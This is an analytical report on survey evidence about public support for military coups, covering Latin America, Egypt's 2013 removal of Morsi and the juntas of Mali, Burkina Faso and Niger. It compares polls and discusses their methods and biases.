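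The pattern is reversed in Latin America, where 45% of the poorest fifth said in 2021 that corruption would justify a coup, compared with 35% of the richest fifth. But Bell found in 2010 that the poorest there were no more tolerant of coups than people in the middle, and that the difference came mainly from the richest fifth. Across 39 African countries, Africa in Fact found no link between poverty and approval of army rule.

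People with something to lose may be more willing to accept a coup than the very poor. In AmericasBarometer interviews, people whose households receive money from relatives abroad are at least three percentage points more likely to justify a coup in response to crime or corruption. The gap is widest among those who describe their own finances as good. One explanation is that thieves and corrupt officials take some of the money, so the family wants quick action. Families with emigrants may also differ from their neighbours in other ways, and the link between receiving money and justifying a coup over corruption weakens when recipients are compared with otherwise similar people.

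Hard times could still weaken democracy in ways that a comparison of rich and poor would miss, because a slump could make both groups more impatient without changing the gap between them. In 2023 about a third of adults in Latin America and the Caribbean said their household had recently run out of food, and pessimism about the economy reached a record, according to Vanderbilt University's *Support for democracy in the Americas remains low* (2023). Zechmeister, who directs the LAPOP Lab, argued there that people without a minimum standard of living will start to wonder about other ways of governing.

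Support for takeovers varies more consistently with education than with poverty. In 2021, 33% of Latin Americans with some education beyond secondary school said corruption would justify a coup, compared with about 42% of those with less education. More educated Africans also approve less of army rule, although Tuki found no clear difference in Niger.

Age matters even more. In Latin America, 48% of people aged 18 to 25 would have justified a coup, compared with 26% of those over 65. However, LAPOP's *The Pulse of Democracy in the Americas* (2023), which draws on almost twenty years of surveys, concludes that the generation that grew up after the region's dictatorships is more committed to democracy than its elders. Both findings can be true if people become less tolerant of coups as they age, since young adults could be more tolerant than older people are now but less tolerant than those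 older people were at the same age.

In Africa, each successful coup in a country's past is associated with about 9% higher odds that a person approves of army rule, a weaker link than it may sound. If 20% of people approved in a country with no successful coups, approval would be about 21.5% in a country with one and about 36% in a country with nine. Burkina Faso has had nine, but its 70% approval is far above what this pattern alone would suggest. Latin America has no such simple pattern. Argentina and Guatemala both lived under brutal military governments, yet in 2010 only 21% of Argentines said corruption would justify a coup, compared with 53% of Guatemalans.

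### Fear, or lost faith in lawful remedies

A crisis may make people more tolerant of a takeover because it frightens them. Frightened people want protection quickly and may care less about who provides it or by what right. A crisis may also make people lose faith in lawful remedies. Even calm people may accept a takeover if they have concluded that the police, the courts and the next election will not solve the problem. Fear and loss of faith often occur together. A massacre, for example, both terrifies people and exposes a weak government.

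Bell's results suggest that corruption makes people more tolerant of a coup by eroding their faith in public institutions, not through alarm alone. People who considered corruption widespread were no more tolerant of a coup. Greater tolerance was linked instead to having to pay bribes and believing that the government was doing nothing about them. When Bell added a measure of trust in public institutions, the government's perceived efforts no longer made a significant difference, which suggests that those efforts matter because they sustain trust.

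The evidence that fear increases support for a takeover is stronger in Burkina Faso. After successful attacks, people became more afraid of extremists and more willing to accept curfews and roadblocks. Approval of army rule also rose, then faded within a few years, as one might expect if fear had caused it. But trust in both the president and the army fell, and people who had turned to the soldiers for protection would presumably have trusted them more. Burkinabè may have approved of army rule because they had given up on civilian government, even though they had a low opinion of the army.

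Evidence from Peru does not fit either explanation well. In *Political Support, Political Skepticism and Political Stability in New Democracies*, Seligson and Carrión (2002) analysed a 1996 in-person survey of 1,508 Peruvians. Approval of coups was lowest among mildly sceptical people and higher both among those who rejected the political system and among those who supported it uncritically. If coups appealed only to people who had lost faith in the system, approval would have fallen steadily as support for the system rose.

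A likely reason is that Alberto Fujimori was still president four years after his self-coup, so the system's strongest supporters were backing a man who had already closed Congress with the army's help. Loss of faith in the system explains only one side of the V. It may still matter a good deal in Peru. *Peru: Deep Political Dissatisfaction Weakens Support for Democracy* (Carrión and Zárate, 2023) links weak support for democracy there to discontent with the country's politics.

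Lost faith probably explains acceptance of a takeover better than fear does when the crisis is corruption, while both seem to contribute when it is armed violence. A survey experiment could separate the two more cleanly by describing the same frightening crisis to all respondents but telling only half of them that an honest election was six months away. If fear drives acceptance, hearing about the election should make little difference.

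### Blocked elections, and a coup next door

There is little evidence on whether a blocked election makes people more willing to accept a takeover, though it ought to be a powerful justification because it removes the main lawful remedy. The takeover questions in the AmericasBarometer and Afrobarometer don't mention blocked elections. Across 21 African electoral democracies, people who fear violence at elections think less of democracy and are more willing to return to an old autocratic regime, but violence at an election is a different problem from having no real election.

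President Lansana Conté of Guinea took power in a coup in 1984, won three elections that were widely suspected of fraud, and died in office in December 2008. The speaker of the national assembly announced his death at about two in the morning on 23 December, and five hours later Captain Moussa Dadis Camara declared on state radio that the army had taken over. Camara presented the takeover as temporary, promising elections within two years and saying he would not run. Early news reports described Guineans as hopeful, and one Guinean told the BBC that people were looking to the military because it had promised talks with civilians on an interim government, but a few interviews are not enough to establish what the country thought.

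Afrobarometer was interviewing people in Mali and Liberia, two of Guinea's neighbours, when the coup in Guinea took place. *Media Reports of Coup d'etat and Democratic Attitude in Neighboring Countries* (Osaki and Shoji, 2025) compares 1,197 people interviewed in about the nine days before the coup with 701 interviewed afterwards. It combines three questions, on democracy, elections and army rule, into one scale. Support for democracy on this scale was 0.228 standard deviations higher among people interviewed after the coup, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The rise was similar in both countries and larger a week after the coup than in the first few days.

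The timing of the coup depended on Conté's death, so it is unlikely that the people interviewed later were more democratic by chance. Osaki and Shoji also found no change in what Malians and Liberians expected of their economies. The neighbours cannot have been reacting to Camara's later record either, because he did not break his promise and announce his candidacy until 2009, the year his security forces killed at least 150 protesters.

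Osaki and Shoji think the news made people worry about a coup in their own country. The survey did not ask about that worry, so they infer it mainly by ruling out other explanations. If they are right, fear may push people away from soldiers when soldiers are the danger. The Malians and Liberians also had no hated president of their own to remove, and Conté's misrule had done them little harm. The interviews ended on 31 December, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted. By 2022, after several coups of their own, Malians were more willing to accept a takeover than people in any other country Afrobarometer surveyed.

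## How much of Egypt backed the army's takeover in July 2013?

Probably a clear majority of Egyptians backed the takeover in the first week, and about half did within a year. Several pollsters were already working in Egypt when the army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, so there is more evidence about public approval of this coup than of almost any other. But the published figures for support range from 26% to 73%, and the pollsters asked different questions of different people.

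### Morsi's year in office

Egyptians had recently lived under temporary military rule. When protests brought down the dictator Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, a council of generals took power and promised to govern only until the country had elected leaders. The generals kept that promise on 30 June 2012, when they handed power to Morsi, the candidate of the Islamist Muslim Brotherhood and Egypt's first freely elected president (Williamson 2021, *Popular Politics in Egypt*).

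That November, Morsi issued a decree that expanded his powers and stopped judges from challenging his decisions. He later withdrew it, but the Brotherhood pushed through a new constitution in a referendum that two-thirds of voters stayed away from. Gallup's *Egyptians' Views of Government Crashed Before Overthrow* reports that 57% of Egyptians had confidence in the national government around the time of the decree, and 29% in mid-June 2013.

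A petition campaign called Tamarod ("rebellion") began in April 2013, demanding an early presidential election. It called for protests on 30 June, a year after Morsi took office, and enormous crowds turned out. The army gave Morsi an ultimatum, and on 3 July the defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, announced on television that the army had removed Morsi and suspended the constitution.

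Sisi presented the takeover purely as temporary custody. He promised new presidential and parliamentary elections and said the army would stay out of politics afterwards. Egypt held a presidential election in May 2014, which Sisi won, but Williamson calls it manipulated.

### The petition and the crowds

Tamarod's petition supposedly had 22 million signatures. Nobody verified them, as the column *This is the one thing Donald Trump, Syria's Bashar al-Assad* points out, but the US State Department still spoke of 22 million people making their voices heard. Egypt had between 55 and 60 million adults, so nearly four in ten would have had to sign. In late June the Egyptian pollster Baseera found that 39% of people supported Tamarod, according to The Cairo Review's *Public Attitudes on the Eve of Morsi's Fall*. The petition could therefore have reached 22 million only if almost every supporter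 signed.

The claims about the crowds are harder to believe. According to Talking Points Memo's *From CNN's Ben Wedeman …* (2013), an unnamed military source told Reuters that 14 million people had marched, a number Reuters found "implausibly high". A retired general told CNN on the evening of the takeover that the number was 33 million. BBC's *Counting crowds* (2013) found no reliable source for any of the estimates, and its Cairo correspondent pointed out that Tahrir Square, the centre of the protests, holds about half a million.

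In *How Egypt's generals used street protests to stage a coup*, the political scientist Neil Ketchley adds up the crowd sizes that Egyptian news media reported for more than 140 protests on 30 June and gets a total of a little over 1 million. News reports miss small gatherings, so the true number may be higher, and the BBC's correspondent thought it was in the millions. Even so, turnout was far below the roughly 17 million implied by a Baseera poll, in which 30% of Egyptians said they intended to join in.

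### The polls in date order

Four pollsters that described their methods asked directly about the army's takeover. The American firm Zogby Research Services reported the earliest result in *After Tahrir* (2013) and asked again that September, as The National reported in *Narrow majority of Egyptians oppose military's Morsi ouster, poll finds*. D3 Systems' *After the Coup* describes a telephone survey that was already under way when the army moved. YouGov ran two online surveys in summer 2013. The fourth pollster asked in spring 2014, for Pew Research Center's *One Year after Morsi's Ouster, Divides Persist on El-Sisi, Muslim Brotherhood* (2014).

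| Interviews | Pollster | Sample | Question, shortened | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April–12 May 2013 | Zogby Research Services | 5,029, face to face | Support the military temporarily assuming control? | 44% | 56% |
| 27 June–1 July | D3 Systems | 501, by phone | Good or bad for Egypt if the armed forces took over? | 70% | 25% |
| 3–7 July | YouGov | 1,007, online | Support Morsi's removal? | 60% | not given |
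| 5–8 July | D3 Systems | 500, by phone | Support the armed forces' action to remove Morsi? | 73% | 26% |
| 5–25 August | YouGov | 898, online | Support Morsi's removal? | about 60% | 31% |
| 16–28 September | Zogby, in The National | 1,405 interviews | Was the army right to depose Morsi? | 46% | 51% |
| 10–29 April 2014 | Pew Research Center | 1,000, face to face | Favour the military's removal of Morsi? | 54% | 43% |

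Morsi's ratings before the takeover vary almost as much. In Pew Research Center's *Egyptians Increasingly Glum* (2013), 53% viewed him favourably and 73% thought the army was a good influence. The interviews ended on 23 March, more than three months before his removal, although Pew later described the survey as taking place just weeks before it. In April and May, 27% of Zogby's respondents considered Morsi credible. Baseera put approval of his performance at 78% after his first hundred days, 42% in late May and 32% in late June.

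Zogby's spring question is the only one in the table with the word "temporarily", so it comes closest to measuring support for custody. Most people said no, although 94% had confidence in the army, so at least half of Egyptians trusted the army but did not want it in charge even temporarily. Only 1% of those with confidence in the Brotherhood's party supported temporary army rule, compared with about 60% of everyone who trusted the opposition or no party.

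In late June, Baseera asked people how the political crisis might end. The most common answer was an early presidential election, with military intervention second.

According to D3's summary, support for the coup was 70% beforehand and 73% afterwards. But the slides behind it, by Brezinski, Rae and Solomon (2014), show that D3 asked one sample before the coup whether a takeover would be good for Egypt, and a different sample afterwards whether they supported the one that had happened. Between the two surveys, D3 also raised the share of mobile phones from 50% to 70% and began matching interviewers to respondents of the same sex. Chance could produce a gap of about six points between samples of that size, so the rise from 70% to 73% is not evidence of how the coup itself changed opinion.

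Other answers in the D3 survey changed much more. The share who thought Egypt was heading in the right direction rose from 37% to 67%, and the share who called the economy good rose from 30% to 55%. Since an economy cannot improve that much in a week, people seem to have been expressing relief or hope, and the same mood would have affected their answers to a question about the coup.

One poll, by the Egyptian Center for Media Studies and Public Opinion, found the opposite, with 26% supporting the coup and 63% opposing it, according to Middle East Monitor (2013). The published account mentions a "random sample" and a "credibility rate" above 95%, but not how many people took part or how the pollsters reached them, so the poll deserves little weight beside six surveys that describe their methods.

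Two more polls in July did not measure support for the takeover itself. Egypt Independent's *Opinion poll* reports that 71% of the 2,214 people Baseera telephoned on 20 and 21 July did not sympathise with the protests in support of Morsi, while 20% did. Someone could dislike those protests and still think the army had been wrong. Daily News Egypt's *Attitudes in the Post-Tamarod, Post-Morsi Era* reports that 93% of the 5,042 people Zogby interviewed face to face in the second half of the month had confidence in the army, but almost two-thirds were waiting to see whether the interim government would deliver the new constitution and more inclusive democracy it had promised.

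### Who was for it and who was against

Egyptians' views of the takeover split by how they had voted in the 2012 presidential election. In YouGov's August survey, 95% of those who had voted in the run-off for Ahmed Shafiq, Mubarak's last prime minister, supported Morsi's removal, as did 81% of those who had not voted. About six in ten Morsi voters opposed it.

That leaves up to four in ten Morsi voters who did not oppose his removal. Many people probably were never Brotherhood supporters and voted for Morsi in the run-off only to keep Shafiq out. This would also explain why Ketchley found significantly smaller protests in provinces where Morsi had done well in the first round, when voters had a wider choice. Most of his core supporters did not march against him, although *How Morsi Let Egyptians Down* (Foreign Policy, 2013) describes a survey showing that some had lost confidence in him by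 then.

Support also varied by religion and income. In Zogby's spring poll, 61% of Christians and 42% of Muslims supported temporary military control. A year later, Pew found that 71% of people on low incomes favoured Morsi's removal, compared with 50% of those on high incomes.

### Why the numbers differ

YouGov could reach only Egyptians who were online, and D3 only households with a telephone. Both groups were probably more urban than the country as a whole, which would lead the polls to overstate support for the takeover, since Tamarod was more popular in cities and Morsi's support was strongest in the rural south. But both groups were probably also richer, and if Pew's later finding about income already held in July, missing the poor would lead the polls to understate support, so the net error could go either way.

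Question wording matters at least as much. In YouGov's July poll, 71% of respondents backed the army's ultimatum to Morsi and 60% backed the removal that followed, so at least 11% backed the ultimatum but not the removal. In September, Zogby asked whether the army had been right, which is a harder test than asking whether people were in favour, because someone can be glad that a president has gone and still think the army should not have removed him.

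Much also happened between the surveys. Security forces killed at least 1,000 pro-Morsi demonstrators between July and October, according to Williamson, including hundreds at Cairo's Rabaa Square on 14 August. YouGov's August interviews began before that massacre and ended after it, and Zogby's September interviews began a month later. By April 2014 the repression had killed more than 3,000 people, write Ketchley and Biggs (2014), in *What is the Egyptian anti-coup movement protesting for?*

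Fear may have distorted the later answers. The new government controlled most of the media and described its opponents as terrorists, so some people who disliked the coup presumably kept quiet. The Arabist's *Zogby says Egypt "split down the middle" on coup* (2013) suggested that sceptics were more numerous than they looked. But fear did not silence everyone. In Zogby's poll, 51% said the army had been wrong, and in 2014, with Morsi in jail, 42% told Pew that they viewed him favourably. In October 2016, a survey using an indirect method designed for sensitive subjects still found that 58% of Egyptians viewed Sisi positively.

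### The fall in support

The table's figures come from three pollsters, so comparisons within one pollster's work are safer than comparisons across them. Pew had found much better ratings for Morsi than Zogby had even before the coup. The apparent fall from 73% in July to 46% in September, and the partial recovery that followed, may therefore partly reflect differences between pollsters.

Polls show that the army lost a good deal of goodwill. Zogby found that confidence in it fell from 93% in July 2013 to 70% in September. In Pew's polls, the share who thought it a good influence fell from 88% after Mubarak's fall to 73% in March 2013 and 56% in April 2014. YouGov, the only pollster to ask about Morsi's removal twice after it happened, found about 60% in favour both times. Support for the removal probably did fall after August, but no pollster asked the same question both early and late enough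 to prove it.

Most of the support the army lost in the Zogby polls was among Egyptians who had confidence in the Brotherhood. The pollster, James Zogby, argues in *In fact, Zogby's poll has no good news for the Brotherhood* that opposition to the coup came mainly from this third of the population, and that the army still had the confidence of nearly 90% of the rest. He overstates the rest's support for the coup by calling it "overwhelming", since his firm's report, as quoted by The Arabist, puts it at almost two-thirds. If all 34% who had confidence in the Brotherhood thought the army was wrong, another 17% of Egyptians thought so without having any confidence in the Brotherhood.

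Many Egyptians who still supported the takeover in 2014 were critical of the government it had produced. In Pew's survey that year, 53% of them said the government did not respect personal freedoms, and 23% called the army a bad influence.

The new rulers' account of the killings also persuaded some Egyptians. In a survey experiment by Williamson and a colleague, people who read security agency reports portraying the victims of police killings as violent terrorists became more willing to accept the repression as justified. Evidence from human rights groups could cancel this effect, but the government was suppressing those groups.

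### Rescue, revolution or coup

Morsi's removal was a coup by the definition used for Madagascar, regardless of public support. Brookings' *How Morsi Let Egyptians Down* notes that defenders of the takeover argued that an act with so much popular backing could not be a coup. Common Dreams (2013) called it a "revocouption".

Most Egyptians did not consider the takeover a coup. In July, 64% told D3 it had not been a military coup, while 34% said it had. Two-thirds of YouGov's respondents called it a revolution and 27% a military coup. In August, YouGov asked whether it was "an attempt to rescue the country" or "a coup", and six in ten chose the first description. Six in ten Morsi voters called it a coup, compared with 1% of Shafiq voters.

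People mostly chose these labels according to which side they were on, but not always. In D3's poll, 34% of respondents called the takeover a coup and only 26% opposed it, so at least 8% called it a coup without opposing it. YouGov's August poll had respondents choose between "rescue" and "coup", so they could not answer that the army had rescued the country by means of a coup.

Supporters generally did not deny that Morsi had won office fairly. In YouGov's July survey, 70% agreed that the 2012 election had been free and fair, and 76% said the army had acted to fulfil the popular will. Sisi likewise told his officers that they had moved at the people's insistence. Crowds in Tahrir Square cheered the army's helicopters and chanted that the army and the people were "one hand", according to the London Review of Books' *In Tahrir Square*.

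Some supporters also thought they were removing an autocrat rather than interrupting a democracy. Williamson cites research showing that fewer Egyptians considered their country democratic in April 2013, under an elected president, than in June 2011, under the generals.

When YouGov asked in August who should be in charge in 12 months, about six in ten respondents chose a civilian government and three in ten chose the army. But among Shafiq's voters, who supported the takeover most strongly, 54% chose the army. Many of the takeover's firmest supporters, then, were not drawn to it by the promise of a quick return to civilian rule.

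### A popular correction, or a takeover the army organised?

One interpretation is that the army carried out the wishes of Egyptians who had turned against a failing president. Another is that officers who wanted power back helped create the crisis and the crowds they used to justify their return.

Ketchley accepts that opposition to Morsi was large and real, but not that a majority rose up unaided to welcome military rule. He cites interviews with Interior Ministry officials and former Tamarod members who described how the security services encouraged the protests. He also counted more than 40 attacks on Brotherhood offices between 18 June and 3 July, while police officers were announcing that they would not protect the buildings.

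He also relies on leaked recordings that a pro-Islamist television channel in Istanbul broadcast in March 2015. In one, a speaker said to be Sisi's office manager tells the army's chief of staff that they will need "200" from the money in Tamarod's account that the United Arab Emirates had transferred. The New York Times could not authenticate the recordings (*Recordings Suggest Emirates and Egyptian Military Pushed Ousting of Morsi*, 2015), and Egyptian officials called them fabricated. VOC FM reported that a forensic analysis later found no sign of fabrication in some of the recordings, but it is unclear whether the Tamarod call was among them.

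Even if the recording is genuine, it proves less than Ketchley suggests. The sum appears to be 200,000, or about $30,000 if the currency was Egyptian pounds, which would not pay for a national uprising. The Arabist's *Recordings Suggest Emirates and Egyptian Military Pushed Ousting of Morsi* also notes that other reports date the call to early 2014, after Morsi's removal. If they are right, the recording would show that the army controlled Tamarod's money after the coup, but not that it paid for the protests beforehand. The interviews and the behaviour of the police are better evidence.

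The army had its own reasons to act, which polls of the general public don't measure. *The Soldier and the Sheikh*, which draws on a survey of 2,000 Egyptian military personnel, finds that Morsi's challenges to the army's powers and businesses increased support for the coup within its ranks. MERIP's *Rays of Hope in Egypt* (2013) argues, however, that his constitution had left the army's secret budget and business empire alone.

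The polls show that Tamarod did not create most of the hostility to Morsi. In a Zogby poll that began on 4 April, the month the campaign started, only 27% of people had confidence in the presidency. The polls also contradict both the claim that the nation was united behind the army, since a quarter or more opposed the takeover even in July, and the claim that only a small minority supported it.

The polls cannot show why people had turned against Morsi. Crime and disorder damaged support for the new democracy, and Williamson reports evidence that the security agencies deliberately made some of these problems worse. A shopkeeper who blamed Morsi for a robbery would have given pollsters the same answer whether the police had been overwhelmed or had stayed away on purpose.

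The two readings are therefore compatible. Egyptians had good reasons of their own to want Morsi gone, and parts of the state helped them remove him. The army's role may have mattered most in deciding what came next. Tamarod had asked for an early election, which was also the solution Baseera's respondents mentioned most often, but the election was held only after the army had taken power, and Sisi won it.

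## How deep is support for the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger?

Most Malians seem to have backed their junta for years after it took power, though direct survey questions probably overstate its support. The evidence from Niger and Burkina Faso is much thinner. The best-known poll in Niger mainly reached educated men, and hardly any polling in Burkina Faso covers the captain who now rules the country.

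Soldiers carried out five successful coups in the three countries between 2020 and 2023. In Mali, they removed the elected president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, in August 2020, saying the public wanted an end to misrule and insecurity. They accepted an 18-month transition, but Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the coup, took full control in May 2021 by arresting the interim president and prime minister. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant-Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba seized power in January 2022, blaming the elected president for failing to stop the jihadist insurgency. Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Damiba that September, making the same complaint about him, and agreed to restore constitutional government by July 2024. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani deposed President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, citing corruption and insecurity, and said the transition would last no more than three years.

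None of the three rulers kept to his timetable. Burkina Faso extended its transition by five years in 2024, and Mali gave Goïta a renewable five-year term in 2025. Tchiani's new term in Niger runs until at least 2030, according to The Conversation's *Niger’s failed coup is a warning to the Sahel’s military rulers* (2026). The later polls in Mali therefore measure support for a ruler who had already stayed past his promised date.

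### Mali's polls, 2020 to 2025

Malians did not seem to want a military government before the first coup. Afrobarometer (2020) interviewed 1,200 adults in March and April 2020 and found strong trust in the army, but also strong support for democracy and rejection of military rule. Egyptians gave pollsters similar answers in spring 2013.

Opinion on Keïta's removal was also more divided than the cheering crowds suggested. *Que pensent les Malien(ne)s ?* (2020), a survey published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung two months after the coup, found that 53% of respondents thought Keïta could not have stayed in power, while 37% thought he should have finished his term. Yet 75% were satisfied with how the interim president was chosen, so at least 12% thought Keïta should have finished his term but were still satisfied with how his successor was chosen.

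The foundation has run this survey, the Mali-Mètre, since 2012, and regularly asks whether the country's general situation has improved over the past 12 months. More than 80% of respondents said it had in two of the three surveys from 2021 to 2023, but fewer than 45% did in the other, probably the 2021 one. That would fit a December 2020 poll, taken four months after the first coup, in which 73% of Malians thought the country was heading in the wrong direction. If the low figure is from 2021, the mood improved most after Goïta had taken full control and quarrelled with France, rather than straight after Keïta fell.

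Support in Mali was nearly unanimous by January 2024. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mali-Mètre 2024* (2024), 96% of 2,055 respondents were satisfied with how the authorities were managing the transition, and 87% approved of the decision to postpone elections. The survey's timing favored the junta, since the army had recaptured Kidal, a northern town that rebels had held for years, two months earlier.

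One widely repeated figure from this survey seems to be slightly wrong. The African Mirror's *Winning hearts and power*, an article by the researchers Morten Bøås and Viljar Haavik, reports that nine in ten respondents thought Mali was moving in the right direction. The foundation's summary reports that 81% thought the general situation had improved over the past year and 95% expected it to improve over the next six months. The 95% figure may be the source of the "nine in ten", but expecting improvement is not quite the same as approving of the country's direction.

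A year later, support was still high but less enthusiastic, as Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2025) found in interviews with 2,220 people.

| Answer | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The country's general situation has improved | 81% | 69% |
| Trusts the transitional authorities | 82% | 77% |
| Trusts the president more than the government or the appointed legislature | 86% | 72% |
| Very satisfied with Mali's cooperation with Russia | 83% | 65% |

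Respondents chose middling answers more often than the year before, and food and youth unemployment now worried them more than insecurity did. Just under a third thought an election was likely in 2025, but an overwhelming majority said they would vote if there was one. People who had approved of postponing the election had not necessarily given up on having one.

The Mali-Mètre is a survey of cities, but more than half of Malians live in the countryside, where most of the war takes place. Interviewers fill quotas for age, sex and level of education instead of drawing names at random. In 2024 they covered the capital, Bamako, and nine regional capitals, but not Kidal. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mali-Mètre 2024* (2024) explains that the region was too dangerous for interviewers and that the make-up of the town's population had changed a good deal. People who had lived under the rebels, or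 had fled from the army, were therefore among those least likely to be interviewed. Kidal is too small for its absence to change the national figure much, but the absence of villages could.

### How much of the support is fear?

Near-unanimous answers under a military government are reason for suspicion. The national statistics institute has officially approved the Mali-Mètre, and a cautious respondent could easily mistake the interviewer for a state employee. The foundation itself cautions readers of the 2025 results that the junta had increasingly restricted political expression, and it mentions the arrest of critics.

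In 2024, about 70% of respondents said corruption was high and 78% agreed that the justice system was corrupt, while 99% were satisfied with the security forces. They may have answered honestly and admired the army, but it is equally possible that they criticised only the institutions they knew were safe to criticise.

Mali has better evidence on this question than most countries under military rule, because researchers ran a list experiment there in July and August 2021, shortly after Goïta's second coup. *Measuring insecurity-related experiences and preferences in a fragile State* (Bertelli, Calvo and colleagues, 2023) describes telephone interviews with 1,509 adults from across the country. A randomly chosen half heard a list that included the statement "Today's Mali should be ruled by the army". The other half heard the list without that statement and then answered a direct question about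 army rule.

Of those who answered directly, 74.0% said the army should rule. The list gave an estimate of 63.2%, so the direct question seems to have overstated support by about 11 points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 72%, a majority even at the low end, and the overstatement anywhere from about 1 to 20 points.

Much of the gap between the direct and list estimates may come from people declining to answer rather than lying. Of the 764 people asked directly about army rule, 99 (13%) skipped the question. Only three people skipped a question about whether anyone in their household had been physically assaulted. If all 99 opposed army rule, support among everyone questioned directly would be about 64%, almost the same as the list estimate. Bertelli and colleagues note that they cannot separate the two ways of hiding an opinion. Still, a high refusal rate in any poll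 taken under a junta is best treated as possible opposition.

The overstatement was largest among people who had not completed primary school. When asked directly, 76% of them said they wanted the army to rule, compared with an estimated 58% in the list experiment. Among people with more schooling, the two methods gave about the same result. Less educated people may have felt more exposed, or been more eager to tell an educated caller what they thought the caller wanted to hear. Another explanation is that counting statements over the telephone is difficult, and earlier research has found list experiments less reliable among people with little education. The interviewers first practised with each respondent on a trial list, which should have helped.

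People also exaggerated their hostility to foreign troops. When asked directly, 25% said they trusted the foreign forces in Mali, which included several thousand French soldiers, but the list estimate was 36%. The gap was about 20 points in areas where those forces had fought. Most people still distrusted these forces, but admitting to trusting the French had evidently become awkward.

An 11-point overstatement is fairly ordinary. Bertelli and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies in which people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 points. Subtracting 11 points from every later poll in Mali would be a mistake, though, because the list experiment asked who should rule, not whether the rulers were doing well, and it took place before the repression that the foundation describes in 2024 and 2025. Even if fear had inflated satisfaction with the transition by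 as much as 20 points in 2024, about three-quarters of the urban respondents would have been satisfied, so majority support was probably real, although fear can explain why it looked unanimous.

### Poverty or sovereignty?

One common explanation for the popularity of the Sahel's juntas is that democracy left people poor and they turned to soldiers in desperation. Another is that the juntas stood up to France, the former colonial power. Primus (2025), in *Who supports the coup?*, tested both with Afrobarometer's survey of Malians from two years after the first coup. (Afrobarometer's usual sample in Mali is 1,200 adults.)

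Primus counted as core supporters of the junta only people who consistently rated the government well across several policy fields, then estimated which characteristics made someone more likely to be one. Identification with the nation and negative views of Western influence raised the probability from 12% to 40%. Poverty and low education markedly lowered it.

A rise from 12% to 40% is a large effect for opinion research. But even among the Malians whose views best matched the junta's message, about six in ten did not qualify as core supporters. The Mali-Mètre's 96% should be read with this in mind, since many people who say they are satisfied in a short interview do not praise the government consistently when asked about one policy after another.

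The list experiment gives some reason to trust the finding about education. If less educated Malians overstate their support out of fear when asked directly, as they seem to have done in 2021, then their true support is even lower than Afrobarometer's direct answers suggest, and the education gap is larger than Primus found. The same argument weakens his main result a little, because people who felt obliged to praise the junta may also have felt obliged to criticise the West.

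Primus's result shows that resentment of France and support for Goïta go together, but not that the resentment produced the support. By 2022 Malians had heard two years of speeches about French interference, so some of them may have liked Goïta first and taken their view of France from him.

The result also leaves open the possibility that misery contributed to the coup. Afrobarometer attributed the welcome for soldiers in August 2020 to corruption, poor services and economic failure, but a schoolteacher with a secure salary could be angry about all three. People may also welcome a takeover for one reason and keep supporting it for another. *Populist civil society, the Wagner Group and post-coup politics in Mali* describes a public that resented both the politicians who had governed since 1991 and France's military role. Groups that shared this resentment organised to oppose a return to the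 old order.

In *Failed International Interventions and the Making of New Social Contracts in Mali* (2025), which draws on long fieldwork in the country, Bøås and Haavik offer an account of how Goïta turned such feelings into personal support. France had sent 5,000 troops and the United Nations 15,000 peacekeepers, but security kept getting worse. In speeches and through an organised network of online influencers, the junta blamed these foreigners and presented Goïta as an "exceptional man" for "exceptional times". The story borrows from the Malian legend of Sunjata, a hunter and warrior who answers his people's plea for a saviour. The junta offered Malians dignity in return for their sacrifices, while better public services could wait.

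Polls on foreign policy fit this account. In 2024, 92% of the Mali-Mètre's respondents favoured the UN peacekeepers' departure. That December, Afrobarometer asked Malians about leaving the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc that had imposed an embargo on Mali over its delayed elections. More than eight in ten knew about the withdrawal and the new alliance with Burkina Faso and Niger. Overwhelming majorities of those people approved of leaving and thought the alliance would improve security, according to Afrobarometer's *Les Maliens approuvent la sortie de leur pays de la CEDEAO* (2025). They approved of leaving even though Mali is landlocked and depends heavily on its neighbours' ports, as Afrobarometer's *Malians welcome influence of Russia, China, AES* (2025) points out.

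The strongman account is less convincing if it means that Malians care more about dignity than about material conditions. Trust in the authorities slipped in the same year that food became respondents' main worry, and the survey summary links the decline to the junta's failure to fix the electricity supply. Bøås and Haavik study what the junta says, but their evidence of how Malians receive it comes from the same polls that other researchers use.

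In 2020 the soldiers justified taking power by citing an emergency, and they could leave once it ended. The later message, of a struggle for national dignity led by a legendary saviour, has no obvious end and gives little reason to expect an election after 18 months. Malians who back Goïta as a liberator may therefore no longer be supporting temporary custody, and may not be disappointed when he misses a deadline. That would help explain why 87% approved of the postponement.

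### The 78% in Niger

The most quoted figure on Niger comes from a poll that The Economist published less than two weeks after the July 2023 coup. Premise Data, a company that pays people to answer questions on their phones, collected the responses. According to TASS's *Poll reveals Nigeriens’ overwhelming support of coup*, 78% of respondents supported the coup leaders and 73% thought they should stay in power.

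The respondents were mostly well-educated men, and 62% of them lived in the capital, Niamey, home to roughly one in twenty Nigeriens. Most Nigeriens are villagers with little schooling. The poll can give some idea of what educated men in Niamey thought in early August 2023, but it cannot support the headline's claim that Nigeriens as a whole backed the coup.

The 73% also combines people who wanted the junta to stay "for a longer period of time" with people who wanted it to stay "until new elections". It would count both a supporter of temporary custody who hoped for an election in three months and a supporter of military government who hoped Tchiani would rule for 20 years. The combined figure doesn't show which group was larger. TASS, a Russian state news agency, obscured the difference further by leaving the elections out of its opening sentence.

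The timing probably helped the junta too, because ECOWAS was threatening to restore Bazoum by force. In the poll, 54% of respondents opposed any intervention by regional or international organisations. Among those who favoured one, half wanted Russia to carry it out and only 4% chose ECOWAS. TASS's *Poll reveals over 60% of Nigeriens consider Russia country's most reliable partner* adds that those who chose Russia wanted it to side with the coup leaders. Some respondents may have been rallying against a foreign threat more than endorsing Tchiani.

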